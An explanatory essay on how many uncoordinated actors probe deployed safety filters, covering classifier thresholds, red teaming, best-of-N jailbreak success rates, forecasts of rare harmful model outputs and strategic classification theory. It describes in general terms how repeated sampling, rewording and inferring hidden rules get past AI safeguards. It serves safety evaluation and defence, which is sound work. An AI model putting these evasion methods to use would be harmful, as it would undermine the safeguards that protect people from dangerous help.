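# Many uncoordinated actors against one deployed safety filter

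## How separate profit-seekers come to search one filter

A safety filter is an automatic check that an online service runs on what people send to it or ask of it. Email providers use filters against spam, video sites use them against uploads that break the rules or put off advertisers, and AI companies use them against requests for dangerous help. One company builds and runs each filter, but a great many people try to get past it. Most of them have never met, and some earn money whenever their material gets through. Each keeps what worked, drops what failed and copies others who seem to do well. Together they can behave like a program written to find holes in the filter, even though nobody designed or directs the search.

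The idea matters for AI because developers test their safeguards (the measures meant to stop a system from giving harmful help) with fairly small groups before release. If the crowd outside searches for weaknesses differently than the testers did, a safeguard that did well in testing can still do badly once deployed.

### Classifiers and their errors

Most such filters contain a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, here "allow" and "block". The classifier scores each input, and the filter blocks those that score above a threshold set by whoever runs it. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email 0.99, meaning a predicted 99% chance of spam, and another 0.51. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter treats both as spam, but at 0.95 it catches only the first.

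A filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive is legitimate material that the filter blocks, such as a friend's email in the spam folder. A missed case, or false negative, is bad material that the filter lets through. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases missed cases, and lowering it does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both errors, because some honest emails look more like spam than some spam does.

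Google researchers faced this choice with a system that looks for networks of video channels posting "AI slop", or cheap, mass-produced AI material. Mathur, Liu and colleagues, in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, set the thresholds for automatic enforcement high to spare legitimate creators who use AI tools. For sexual material, 95% of what the classifier marked as violations were violations, but it caught only 68% of all violations. For stories read by synthetic voices, it caught 83%. If there were 1,000 violating channels in the sexual category, the classifier would catch 680, miss 320 and wrongly mark about 36 legitimate channels. Human reviewers look at the unclear cases and may catch some of the 320.

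AI safeguards work on the same principle. Anthropic described its own in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Its researchers set limits on false positives, including a limit of 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on a set of real multi-turn conversations, and then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. The system refused an extra 19 of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or 0.38%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a redesigned system that flagged 0.05% of exchanges in ordinary traffic and that human testers found harder to break. A better classifier can therefore reduce both kinds of error, but the operator of any given classifier can reduce one only by increasing the other.

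People wrongly flagged by a filter also complain, which limits how strict it can be. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reported that when YouTube terminated 16 channels with 4.7 billion combined views, human creators who never show their faces on camera said the crackdown on AI slop penalised them too. Keeping such creators on the platform means missing some of the content the filter is meant to catch, and profit-seekers hope to find what it misses.

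### The search loop

Suppose a video site shares its advertising income with uploaders, and several thousand people want some of it. They upload videos, varying the title, voice or length from one attempt to the next. The site responds to every upload. It may block the video, publish it but withhold the advertising money, publish and pay but show it to almost nobody, or recommend it to millions. McClure (2026) reported in *YouTube explains its AI slop policy* that YouTube withholds advertising money from some AI-made videos that it otherwise allows.

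Uploaders' income depends on that response. Those who earned something repeat what they did with small changes, while the rest try something else or give up. Newcomers see which videos have large audiences and imitate them, as happened in the Elsagate affair over disturbing children's videos on YouTube. Each round of uploads therefore contains more of whatever passed in the previous round.

The payoff can be large by local standards. Michigan Public (2025) quoted a student named Garilao who makes AI videos on his own, mostly for fun, and spends one or two hours on each. In his best month he earned $9,000, more than a year's salary in the entry-level job he expected after graduating. His case illustrates the incentive, not rule-breaking, but people who are less careful about the rules have the same incentive.

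The loop can work with very little feedback: in 2019 three YouTube creators went through it deliberately and mapped part of a hidden classifier from one yes-or-no answer per video. Over four months, according to Tubefilter (2019), they tried roughly 15,000 terms as titles of two-second videos with no other content, and noted which titles made a video lose its advertising. Engineers call this black-box search, because the searcher sees only the system's responses. The Daily Dot's *YouTubers expose how keywords like ‘gay’ and ‘lesbian’ lead to demonetization* reports that replacing either of those words with "happy" made the video acceptable to advertisers again. If so, the classifier was producing false positives on harmless material, though YouTube denied discriminating. The creators then published their word list, and Boing Boing's *YouTube demonetizing videos where LGBTQ keywords are said*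 (2019) quotes their advice to use it as a reference when a video loses its advertising. Because the three worked to a shared plan, their search does not show that a crowd could do the same without one.

An uncoordinated population, meaning many actors with similar incentives and no common plan, can act somewhat like an optimizer, a procedure that improves a candidate solution step by step against some measure. Its members try different things, which supplies variation. The platform's decisions, and the money that depends on them, supply selection. Successful videos serve as a memory because they stay online with their view counts for others to study.

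However, no planner can send one group to test titles and another to test formats, or call off a line of attack that looks exhausted. The actors also keep no shared record of failures. A blocked video disappears from view, and a stranger may try the same thing the next week and lose an account over it. This makes the search wasteful and helps the platform, whose engineers can collect the repeated failures and train the next classifier on them. Published lists like the one from 2019 fill in some of the missing record, but they are exceptions, because people competing for the same money are usually secretive or indifferent.

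404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms* compares mass AI content to guessing a password by rapid trial and error. The comparison fits the volume and speed, but it fits less well how creators learn from each attempt. A wrong password reveals almost nothing about the right one, whereas a video that earned a little money is a good starting point for one that earns more.

The actors also do not need to agree on anything. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024), a review of mathematical models, describes how creators compete to appear in recommendations, so the rule that picks the recommendations also shapes what people make. In *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022) modeled this as a game in which every creator adapts content to gain exposure, and suggested that platforms use such models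 to audit an algorithm before deploying it. These models concern competition for attention among creators in general. Applying them to people who want to get forbidden material past a filter is an extension, but a natural one, because a filter also determines who gets an audience.

### Passing the filter and satisfying the rule

Material can defeat the purpose of a filter in two quite different ways, and the remedies differ as well.

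Evasion means getting material that breaks the rules past the filter. For example, a marketplace might ban the sale of fireworks and run a classifier on the text of each listing. If a seller describes a box of rockets as garden decorations and the listing goes up, the classifier has missed a violation, and the marketplace needs a better classifier.

A specification gap exists when material satisfies the written rule, or the measured score, but defeats its purpose. For example, a video site might pay a bonus for educational videos, which it defines as videos of at least ten minutes in which a narrator states true facts. A producer then uploads hundreds of videos of a synthetic voice reading unrelated facts over a picture of a globe. Viewers learn little from these videos, but a perfect classifier would approve them all because the fault is in the definition. Engineers who measure a classifier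 against the written rule will therefore never count them as missed cases.

YouTube made a repair of this second kind in July 2026. According to the Taiwanese report *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」* (TechNews, 2026), the company tightened its rule on inauthentic content and specified which videos earn no advertising money when a channel uploads them in bulk: repetitive low-quality videos, emotionally manipulative ones, and those in which AI-made people discuss sensitive subjects.

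Google's engineers have also begun to treat the two problems separately. In *The Synthetic Gap*, Mathur, Zhao and colleagues describe SAFE, a system in which several AI programs investigate groups of channels. One component looks for violations of existing policy. Another works from a handful of examples to look for material that breaks the "spirit" of a policy, and it can point human staff to holes in the policy. The "synthetic gap" is the time between when a new method of abuse appears and when a countermeasure arrives, during which anyone who copies the method can profit from it. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SAFE uses 4 AI agents to investigate YouTube slop networks*, dates the paper to 28 May 2026 and points out that it contains no test results, so it is unknown how well SAFE works.

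### An open-ended search

Unlike someone attacking a password, a profit-seeker on a platform has no particular target and will accept any combination of material and audience that pays. If a filter stops one wording, the uploader can try another, or switch from politics to pets, from long videos to short ones, or from English to Russian. The uploader can also replace the account. Silverman (2025) reported on research by Alejandro Cuevas, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Nicolas Christin, who studied thousands of YouTube channels that had drastically changed their name, description and subject, typically after being sold to a new owner. The buyer of such a channel also acquires its existing audience.

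The search is open-ended, since no list of forbidden topics or known tricks limits it. This also makes it harder to show that a platform has closed a gap. Fewer violations of one type may mean that the actors gave up, or that they moved to something nobody is counting yet.

### Red teams and populations

Developers look for failures with a red team, a group of people or programs that attacks a system so that its makers can fix it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice from military war games through computer security, and criticizes AI developers for narrowing it to technical faults in models. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's testers describe a broader job, which is to imitate real-world attacks on complete systems. Interviews in *Organization Matters* (2025) show that some red teamers work for outside firms under contract.

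Red teams testing a chatbot most often look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make the model give help its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works on most of the forbidden requests in a field, so someone who has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each question.

A red team and an uncoordinated population can differ on at least six features.

| Feature | Red team | Uncoordinated population |
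|---|---|---|
| Number | From a handful of people to a large public event | Potentially millions, with constant turnover |
| Time | Days to months | As long as the filter is in service |
| Goal | Failures that the developer asked for | Any result that brings a payoff |
| Feedback | Can include detailed grading of each attempt | Blocked or published, paid or unpaid, seen or ignored |
| Cost of failure | Mostly lost time | A lost account, lost income, sometimes legal trouble |
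| Copying | Within the team, with findings going to the developer | From visible successes, often without the developer's knowledge |

Tests of Anthropic's newer classifiers give an idea of how much search effort many users could add up to. Cunningham and colleagues asked testers to find universal jailbreaks that would draw out detailed answers to eight set questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers spent over 1,700 hours on the final system, or about ten months of full-time work for one person. Ten thousand users who each spent ten minutes on the same safeguard would nearly match that total in a single day. The hours are not equally useful, though, because a skilled tester who pursues one goal for weeks may find what ten thousand casual attempts would not, and a user who fears losing an account may stop after the second refusal.

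Some red teams more closely resemble a crowd of uncoordinated actors. *Reality Check* (2025) describes public red teaming, in which ordinary people try a system under controlled conditions and may find uses that experts did not anticipate. The participants are numerous and varied, but the organiser still sets their incentives, and the exercise ends on a set date.

### A few large operators instead?

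A rival hypothesis is that a small number of organised operators, each with staff, a budget and a plan, do most of the damage. This explains much of the same evidence. Many accounts posting similar material would belong to one business, and apparent copying between strangers would be that business reusing its own work.

The hypothesis has a long history in email. beSpacific's *Spamhaus List of World's Top 10 Spammers* reproduces a passage in which Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers, attributed up to 80% of the spam aimed at North America and Europe to around 200 professional gangs. By February 2013, Spamhaus attributed 80% of North American spam to as few as 100 spammers, according to MediaPost's *Nearly 80% of Email Spam Traced to Under 100 Spam Operations* (2013). These figures are shares of volume, so a few gangs could send most of the messages while many smaller senders discovered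 the methods.

Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, exposed "ghost creators" on YouTube, apparently independent commentators who were actors reading scripts. Their nearly identical political videos reached millions of viewers. YouTube then terminated 20 channels, 13 that the reporting had named and seven related ones (Tani and Massara 2026, *YouTube cracks down on 'ghost creators'*). DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes 26 channels with duplicated videos and matching schedules, eight of which stopped posting at the same time and later resumed together. On Facebook, investigators traced 128 pages and groups with AI-made anti-immigrant material to the network of one Sri Lankan operator, according to Indicator. These cases are persuasive evidence about the networks concerned, but weaker evidence about the proportion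 of abuse that comes from networks, because investigators find operators through traces shared by linked accounts, which a lone uploader doesn't leave.

The largest count available leaves it unclear how many separate operators are involved. In their abstract for the Google paper on slop detection, Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) report that the system terminated 50,000 clusters comprising 130,000 channels in six months. They do not name the platform, and Outlook Respawn notes that Google has not confirmed it is YouTube. The average of 2.6 channels per cluster could reflect tens of thousands of small operators, but if every cluster has at least two channels, the same totals could also come from 49,999 pairs and one cluster of 30,002 channels. One operator who hides the links between accounts well may also appear as many clusters, and the system largely passes over people with a single channel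 because it looks for coordination.

The two hypotheses differ on what should happen when a large operator disappears. If a few businesses cause most of the damage, closing one should produce a visible and lasting drop in damage. If a population is searching, other actors should soon take up the same methods, including actors with no connection to the closed business. A mixture is also possible, in which professionals find a gap and many amateurs then exploit it.

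## What happens to rare failures as attempts multiply

A flaw that hardly anyone finds in one attempt may turn up quickly once thousands of people try, whether the filter faces a few organised businesses or a scattered crowd. Elementary probability shows how quickly, and when a larger crowd makes no difference.

### The chance that at least one person succeeds

Suppose that N people each make one serious effort to get past a filter, and that each has the same chance p of succeeding, whatever happens to the others. One person fails with probability 1 − p. Since the efforts are independent, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

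1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 1%, a team of 20 testers has an 18.2% chance of succeeding at least once, so it will usually report that it found nothing. A population of 2,000 will almost certainly get through, with only about a 1 in 540 million chance of failing.

This formula measures collective success, where the filter has failed once anyone beats it. That measure makes sense when a single success does serious harm or when others can copy it. If each success does only a little harm, the expected number of successes, N × p, is more useful. Here it is 20 for the population and 0.2 for the team.

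Real attempts are not always independent. If the 2,000 people have only 50 different ideas, and each idea has a 1% chance of working for everyone and otherwise works for no one, the chance of a success drops to 39.5%. But repeating an idea can work against an AI model, because the model picks its words partly at random and may refuse a request many times before answering it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the likeliest word at every step, it gave harmful help on 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave harmful help at least once for 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

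The value of p also differs from one forbidden request to another. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derived the same formula for repeated attempts and checked it against records of automated attacks on 159 harmful requests. On any single request, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. For most models, the average of that chance over all requests fell much more slowly, following a power law, because a few requests had a tiny p and took very many attempts to break. Putting the average p into the formula therefore overstates how many requests a large number of attempts will break.

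*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows for these differences by fitting a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the success chances of different requests. Using 100 attempts per request, the researchers predicted the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler baseline. In one comparison, the attack method that did worse on a single attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth, so testers who make only a few attempts can misjudge which attack is more dangerous.

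### When everyone faces the same filter

The first calculation assumed that the filter has a gap and that each searcher has a 1% chance of finding it, but nobody knows this before a release. Suppose instead that half of all filters like this one have no gap the searchers could reach, and that in the other half each searcher has a 2% chance of success. A single searcher's overall chance is still 1%, but the results for groups are quite different.

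| Searchers | p = 1% for certain | Half the time no gap, otherwise p = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 16.6% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 49.1% |
| 2,000 | over 99.9% | 50.0% |

For the team of 20, the right-hand figure is half of 1 − 0.98^20, or 16.6%. The two columns barely differ at that size, so the record of small teams would not be enough to tell which is closer to the truth. For the population, the difference is large. The right-hand figure cannot exceed 50%, however many people search, because there is a 50% chance that no gap exists.

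A failed test also means different things in the two cases. If p is certainly 1%, a team's failure is bad luck and gives no information about how the population will do. In the uncertain case, the failure is weak evidence that the filter has no gap. By Bayes' rule, it lowers the probability of a gap from 50% to 40%. That probability would fall below 1% only after 228 testers had all failed.

It is hard to say how often an AI system literally has "no reachable gap". For 82.1% of the requests in the study by Angell and colleagues, Olmo-3-7B produced no harmful answer in 10,000 samples. Some of those requests may never get one, and others may get one in every 50,000 samples, but 10,000 samples are too few to reliably tell the two apart.

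### What a test without failures rules out

When n independent trials produce no failures, the rule of three gives a rough upper end of 3/n for the 95% confidence interval on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − r)^n, and setting this to 5% and solving for r gives about 3/n. The rule works well when n is above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credited the rule to Hanley and recommended it to surgeons who reported a series of operations without complications.

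No failure in 1,000 independent trials therefore still allows a rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, a million attempts would produce 3,000 failures.

The figure of 3,000 is an upper limit and a poor forecast, since the same clean test is also compatible with no failures. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits out of caution can backfire when they enter later predictions or decisions, and recommends stating prior beliefs openly instead. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a filter has a gap. If the gap would let through 2% of attempts, 1,000 clean trials practically rule it out, but if it would let through 0.1%, they only lower its probability to 27%. A million attempts on a filter with that smaller gap would produce about 1,000 failures.

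The rule also assumes that the testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a report lists zero events, readers check how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If a grading program detects only half of a model's harmful answers, the upper limit doubles to 6,000 in a million.

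The million attempts must also resemble the thousand, which is a harder condition to meet. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways, with no attempt at trickery. Rewording often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. Someone who had tested only the original wording would have had no reason to expect this.

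### Forecasting the worst query from a small test

The rule of three uses only the fact that each trial passed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, also measured how close each trial came to failing. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. One query may have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 and another 1 in a billion. A single test of either would almost certainly end in a refusal, but the first is much more dangerous.

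Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method concentrates on the largest quantiles. Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest observed value is a rough estimate of Q(1,000), and the tenth highest is a rough estimate of Q(100). A developer who expects 100,000 queries after release needs Q(100,000), which the test is too small to estimate directly.

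Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of a large sample's maximum tends towards one of three families. They assume the Gumbel family applies, in which the fraction of cases above a given level falls exponentially in the upper tail. The calculation has four steps.

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
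2. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries with a score above ψ. Under the Gumbel assumption, log S(ψ) is close to a straight line, aψ + b, for high scores.
3. Fit a and b by ordinary least squares to the ten highest scores in the test.
4. Set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives −(log n + b)/a. Converting this score back into a probability gives the forecast of Q(n).

Suppose, as an invented example, that the one-in-100 query in a test has an elicitation probability of 10^−8 and the one-in-1,000 query has 10^−4. The exponent halved when n grew tenfold, and on a straight line it halves again with each further tenfold increase. The forecast is then 10^−2 (1%) for the one-in-10,000 query and 10^−1 (10%) for the one-in-100,000 query. A model that looked very safe in the test would be unsafe in a large deployment.

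The forecast quantiles also give the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment is harmful. With one answer per query, this chance is 1 minus the product of (1 − pᵢ) over all queries, where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. This is the formula for N searchers with a separate p for each. Jones and colleagues found that this chance could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability.

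### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiment, the researchers chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents and had a Claude model write 100,000 queries for each, all meant to draw out the answer. They divided these queries into small evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and large sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that simulated deployment. They then forecast the highest elicitation probability in each large set for four versions of Claude. They usually measured the probability of one harmful sentence because this takes much less computation than sampling many answers and grading them.

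The log-normal baseline fits a bell curve to the scores of all the evaluation queries, so ordinary queries largely determine its forecast, whereas the straight line depends only on the ten highest-scoring queries. The line's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders, or about 250, for the baseline. The line's forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Enlarging the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the line's average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude but hardly helped the baseline.

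Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they make a system look safer than it is. The line underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, and the baseline did so in 72%. An unbiased method would underestimate in half, so the line tended to overestimate. Still, a developer who relied on it would have been falsely reassured about one time in three, and an average error of a factor of 50 is too large for many release decisions. The forecast seems most useful as a warning that failures absent from a test may appear as attempts multiply.

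In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of its samples 75% of the time. This experiment is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it covered only 10,000 queries per question.

Angell and colleagues later found a way to measure elicitation probabilities for whole answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted the results to estimate the original model's probabilities. This requires access to the model's inner workings. Using 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests, they predicted the worst-case risk on the other 70% well. This was an easy test, because the second group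 was little more than twice the size of the first and the random split could put rewordings of the same request in both.

### When queries change after release

All of these forecasts assume that queries before and after release come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say that they studied attackers who do not adapt, and that real ones may adjust their queries to the model. This is a serious limit for a population of profit-seekers, because people who copy successes change the distribution by sending more of whatever worked. A query that was one in a million during testing can become one in a hundred within days of somebody publishing it.

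In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) define the probability of a rare failure for a model together with a source of prompts. They estimated how often 12 models produce rare, extremely long answers, and how often ten of those models produce rare, repetitive ones, under artificial distributions of prompts. The estimates varied substantially with the distribution as well as the model. They say their figures are for comparing models and do not predict rates in public use.

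The assumption seems to hold fairly well for ordinary users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took conversations with an older model, had a newer one write the next reply, and used the rate of bad replies to forecast the newer model's rate after release. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulated environment didn't match the real one. Without such mismatches, the change in conversations between releases would have caused an error of at most about a factor of 2.5.

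However, most of those users were not trying to defeat anything, and people in recorded conversations cannot respond to the new model. The method can also find only failures common enough to appear in the sample. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of containing it.

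Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the straight line most directly, in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They applied it to eleven open models, using real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. When they fit the line to only 44 prompts, the forecast was too low for every model at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true value was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, and larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict. When they used 5,000 prompts and five different measures, the average forecast was too high for four of the measures. The direction of the error depends on the measure and the size of the test, so a developer cannot correct for it with a fixed safety margin.

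Forecasts can be too low when the test misses a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum created this situation using a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Specially optimised attack prompts made up 0.32% of the total, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Without any in the test, the line described only the milder prompts. When the researchers drew the test prompts only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the others, the typical error grew from about 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude, and 67 of 70 forecasts were too low.

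They also proved that two distributions of risk scores can be almost identical by standard measures of overall difference and still have an arbitrarily large gap between their extremes, if the deployment is large enough. A developer who checks that test queries look like real traffic on average has therefore not checked the extreme scores, which matter for rare failures.

They propose training the model itself so that its worst failures fall closer to the line. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, and it worked about as well when test and deployment prompts came from different families. In that case, though, the training used samples of the kinds of prompts that appeared in deployment, and developers rarely have samples of what a population will invent after release.

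Jones and colleagues suggest refitting the line on live traffic so the forecast follows changes in what people send. This should work for gradual changes, but it would help less when somebody finds a new method and many others copy it before the next refit.

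## What theory says when people adapt to a classifier they cannot see

Forecasts from a test are most accurate when people keep sending the same kinds of queries. Strategic classification, a branch of machine-learning theory, assumes instead that people know a classifier judges them and spend effort or money changing what they submit to get a better decision. The theory gives simple rules for who will adapt, and less obvious results on whether keeping a filter secret protects it.

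### Who finds it worth adapting

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Every change to a message has some drawback for the spammer, such as weakening the sales pitch. The spammer therefore alters a message only when delivery is worth more than the smallest loss needed to get it past the filter.

The experiment used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The simulated spammer gained 20 points for each spam message delivered and lost 1 for each word added. A standard filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages when the spammer did not adapt, and all 481 when it did. A filter built to expect that adaptation missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the standard filter missed 408 spam messages and the filter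 built to expect adaptation missed 164.

The prepared filter had a large advantage because it was built with knowledge of the spammer's costs, while the spammer was still adapting to the old filter. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for more rounds, the two sides never reached a stable strategy. Spammers dropped words that the filter treated as signs of spam, the next round's data no longer linked those words to spam, and spammers began using them again. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and began to study how an attacker could learn about it from outside.

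The usual form of the theory comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). The defender commits to a rule and publishes it. Each subject then makes a best response, the change that leaves them best off after subtracting the effort or expense. A rejection counts as −1 and an acceptance as +1, so going from rejected to accepted gains 2, and nobody makes a change whose effort or expense amounts to 2 or more.

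The consequences are easy to work out when the classifier uses a single score. For example, a video site might score uploads for quality and accept anything that scores 10 or more, the level that genuine productions reach. Each unit of effort spent on cosmetic changes raises the score by one unit without improving the video. If acceptance is worth 2 units of effort, everyone who starts less than 2 units below the threshold will move up to it, so the site will accept poor videos that began at 8.5 or 9.

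The site can stop them and make its decisions accurate again by raising the threshold to 12. A video that starts below 10 would then need more than 2 units of changes, which is more than acceptance is worth. But a genuine producer whose video starts at 10.5 must now make 1.5 units of cosmetic changes to pass, and keeps only a quarter of the gain from acceptance.

Cheaper tools make this worse. If the cost of cosmetic changes falls by half, poor videos can climb 4 units and the threshold has to rise to 14. Honest producers then pay more even if they also use the cheaper tools. The one at 10.5 spends 1.75 instead of 1.5, and those between 12 and 14, who used to pass without changes, now have to pay as well. Honest producers who start between 10 and 12 and don't use the cheaper tools can no longer afford to pass.

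Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to compute a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure like this one. For costs in general, they proved that even a good approximation is computationally intractable. They also tested their method on review spam from a Brazilian social network, using a deliberately rough guess at spammers' costs. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little, so a defender may benefit from even a rough estimate of adaptation costs.

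### When a long shot pays

The subjects in these models know whether a change will work. Someone facing a hidden filter has only a chance of passing, so trying is worthwhile on average if the pass rate multiplied by the benefit of passing outweighs the effort of an attempt.

If an actor earns $50 for each item that passes, and each item costs $1 to make and submit, the break-even pass rate is 2%. If the cost falls to $0.05, the break-even rate falls to 0.1%. When a filter blocks 99% of such items, each success takes 100 attempts on average. At $1 per attempt, a success costs $100 and the business is unprofitable, but at $0.05 it costs $5, which leaves a profit of $45.

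The filter hasn't become less accurate in this example. To make the business unprofitable again, the filter's operator would have to block more than 99.9% of the items, and doing that with the same classifier would also block more legitimate material. The calculation also helps explain why a crowd may persist with methods that almost always fail. A person who can make only ten attempts might still give up, since at a pass rate of 1% there is a 90% chance that all ten fail.

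### Learning a hidden rule from other people's results

Operators usually hide their rules to make adaptation harder. Hardt and colleagues wrote that secrecy "is not a robust solution", because details leak and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) analyzes what happens when people infer the rule. In its main example, a bank hides its rule for approving loans. Applicants estimate the rule from the applications and results of people they know, then adapt to their estimate.

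The price of opacity is the bank's error rate when applicants respond to the rule they have inferred, minus its error rate when they respond to the published rule. If the price is positive, the bank would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

Small errors in what people infer about a classifier can cause large errors for the defender. In the video site example, the threshold of 12 works only if genuine producers between 10 and 12 move up to it. Suppose they all believe the threshold is 11.9. Those below 11.9 move up to exactly 11.9, and the site blocks them all. The guess is wrong only about videos between 11.9 and 12, and few videos started in that range, but adaptation moves many more into it. Guessing too high does much less damage. If producers believe the threshold is 12.1, only those between 10 and 10.1 decide that moving is not worth the effort, and the rest pass.

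In a simulation by Ghalme and colleagues, hiding the classifier raised its error rate by about 50 percentage points when applicants had seen only a handful of results. The added error levelled off at about 30 points once they had seen around 100, although by then their guesses about the classifier were almost perfect. With 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, the added error fell from about 9 points to about 4 as applicants saw more results, and it persisted when each had seen 4,096. The loan data were real, but the adaptation was simulated and the "correct" answers were the site's own risk grades, so these figures demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure what borrowers do.

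Prosper's records also included a social network, which let the researchers follow individual cases. One simulated borrower would have received a loan if she had left her application unchanged. But nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, altered her application and was refused too. Another had few contacts and wrongly concluded that getting approved would require too many changes to be worthwhile.

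The price of opacity can also be negative, meaning that secrecy reduces errors. If the video site had left its threshold at 10 and published it, producers could have raised every poor video scoring above 8 to 10 and passed. If the site had kept the threshold secret, producers who guessed 9.9 would have stopped just short, which would have corrected the site's mistake of setting the threshold too low. Ghalme and colleagues constructed a simulated population in which the price stayed negative however much the applicants learned.

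For a safety filter, the kind of error matters more than the total. In this model, anyone who passes a hidden rule could also have passed the published one, since knowing the rule only makes it easier to find a change that works. Secrecy therefore never lets extra bad material through, and if it increases total errors, the extra people it blocks include more honest people than cheats. A bank might find that unacceptable, while a company guarding against requests for weapons instructions might accept it. This result assumes that everyone has a single attempt. Someone who can try again will soon correct a near miss, and people who do this for a living are likely to keep trying for longer than honest users with one upload to get through.

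### Hiding the rule in repeated play

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a defender who faces subjects one at a time and updates the rule after mistakes. Subjects cannot see the current rule, but they know all the earlier ones and respond to an average weighted toward recent ones, as college applicants might respond to past years' cut-off scores.

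Hiding the current rule can greatly increase the number of mistakes the defender makes in the worst case. One multiplying factor is about 1/(1 − γ), where γ is between 0 and 1 and rises with the length of subjects' memories. If γ is 0.9, the factor is about 10. Subjects keep adapting to old rules until they forget them, so the defender keeps misjudging them even after finding the right rule. Another factor is the number of different starting points from which subjects can end up looking the same. When there are many, the defender learns little from each mistake.

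These results rest on strong assumptions. Some rule must exist that would classify everyone correctly, the defender must learn the truth about each subject after deciding, and the defender's method must not use randomness. The factors also apply to the worst possible order of arrival. A video site rarely finds out whether each upload was acceptable, and its users don't know its past rules. The delay is still plausible outside the model, since people who learned an old version of a filter will keep acting on it for a while.

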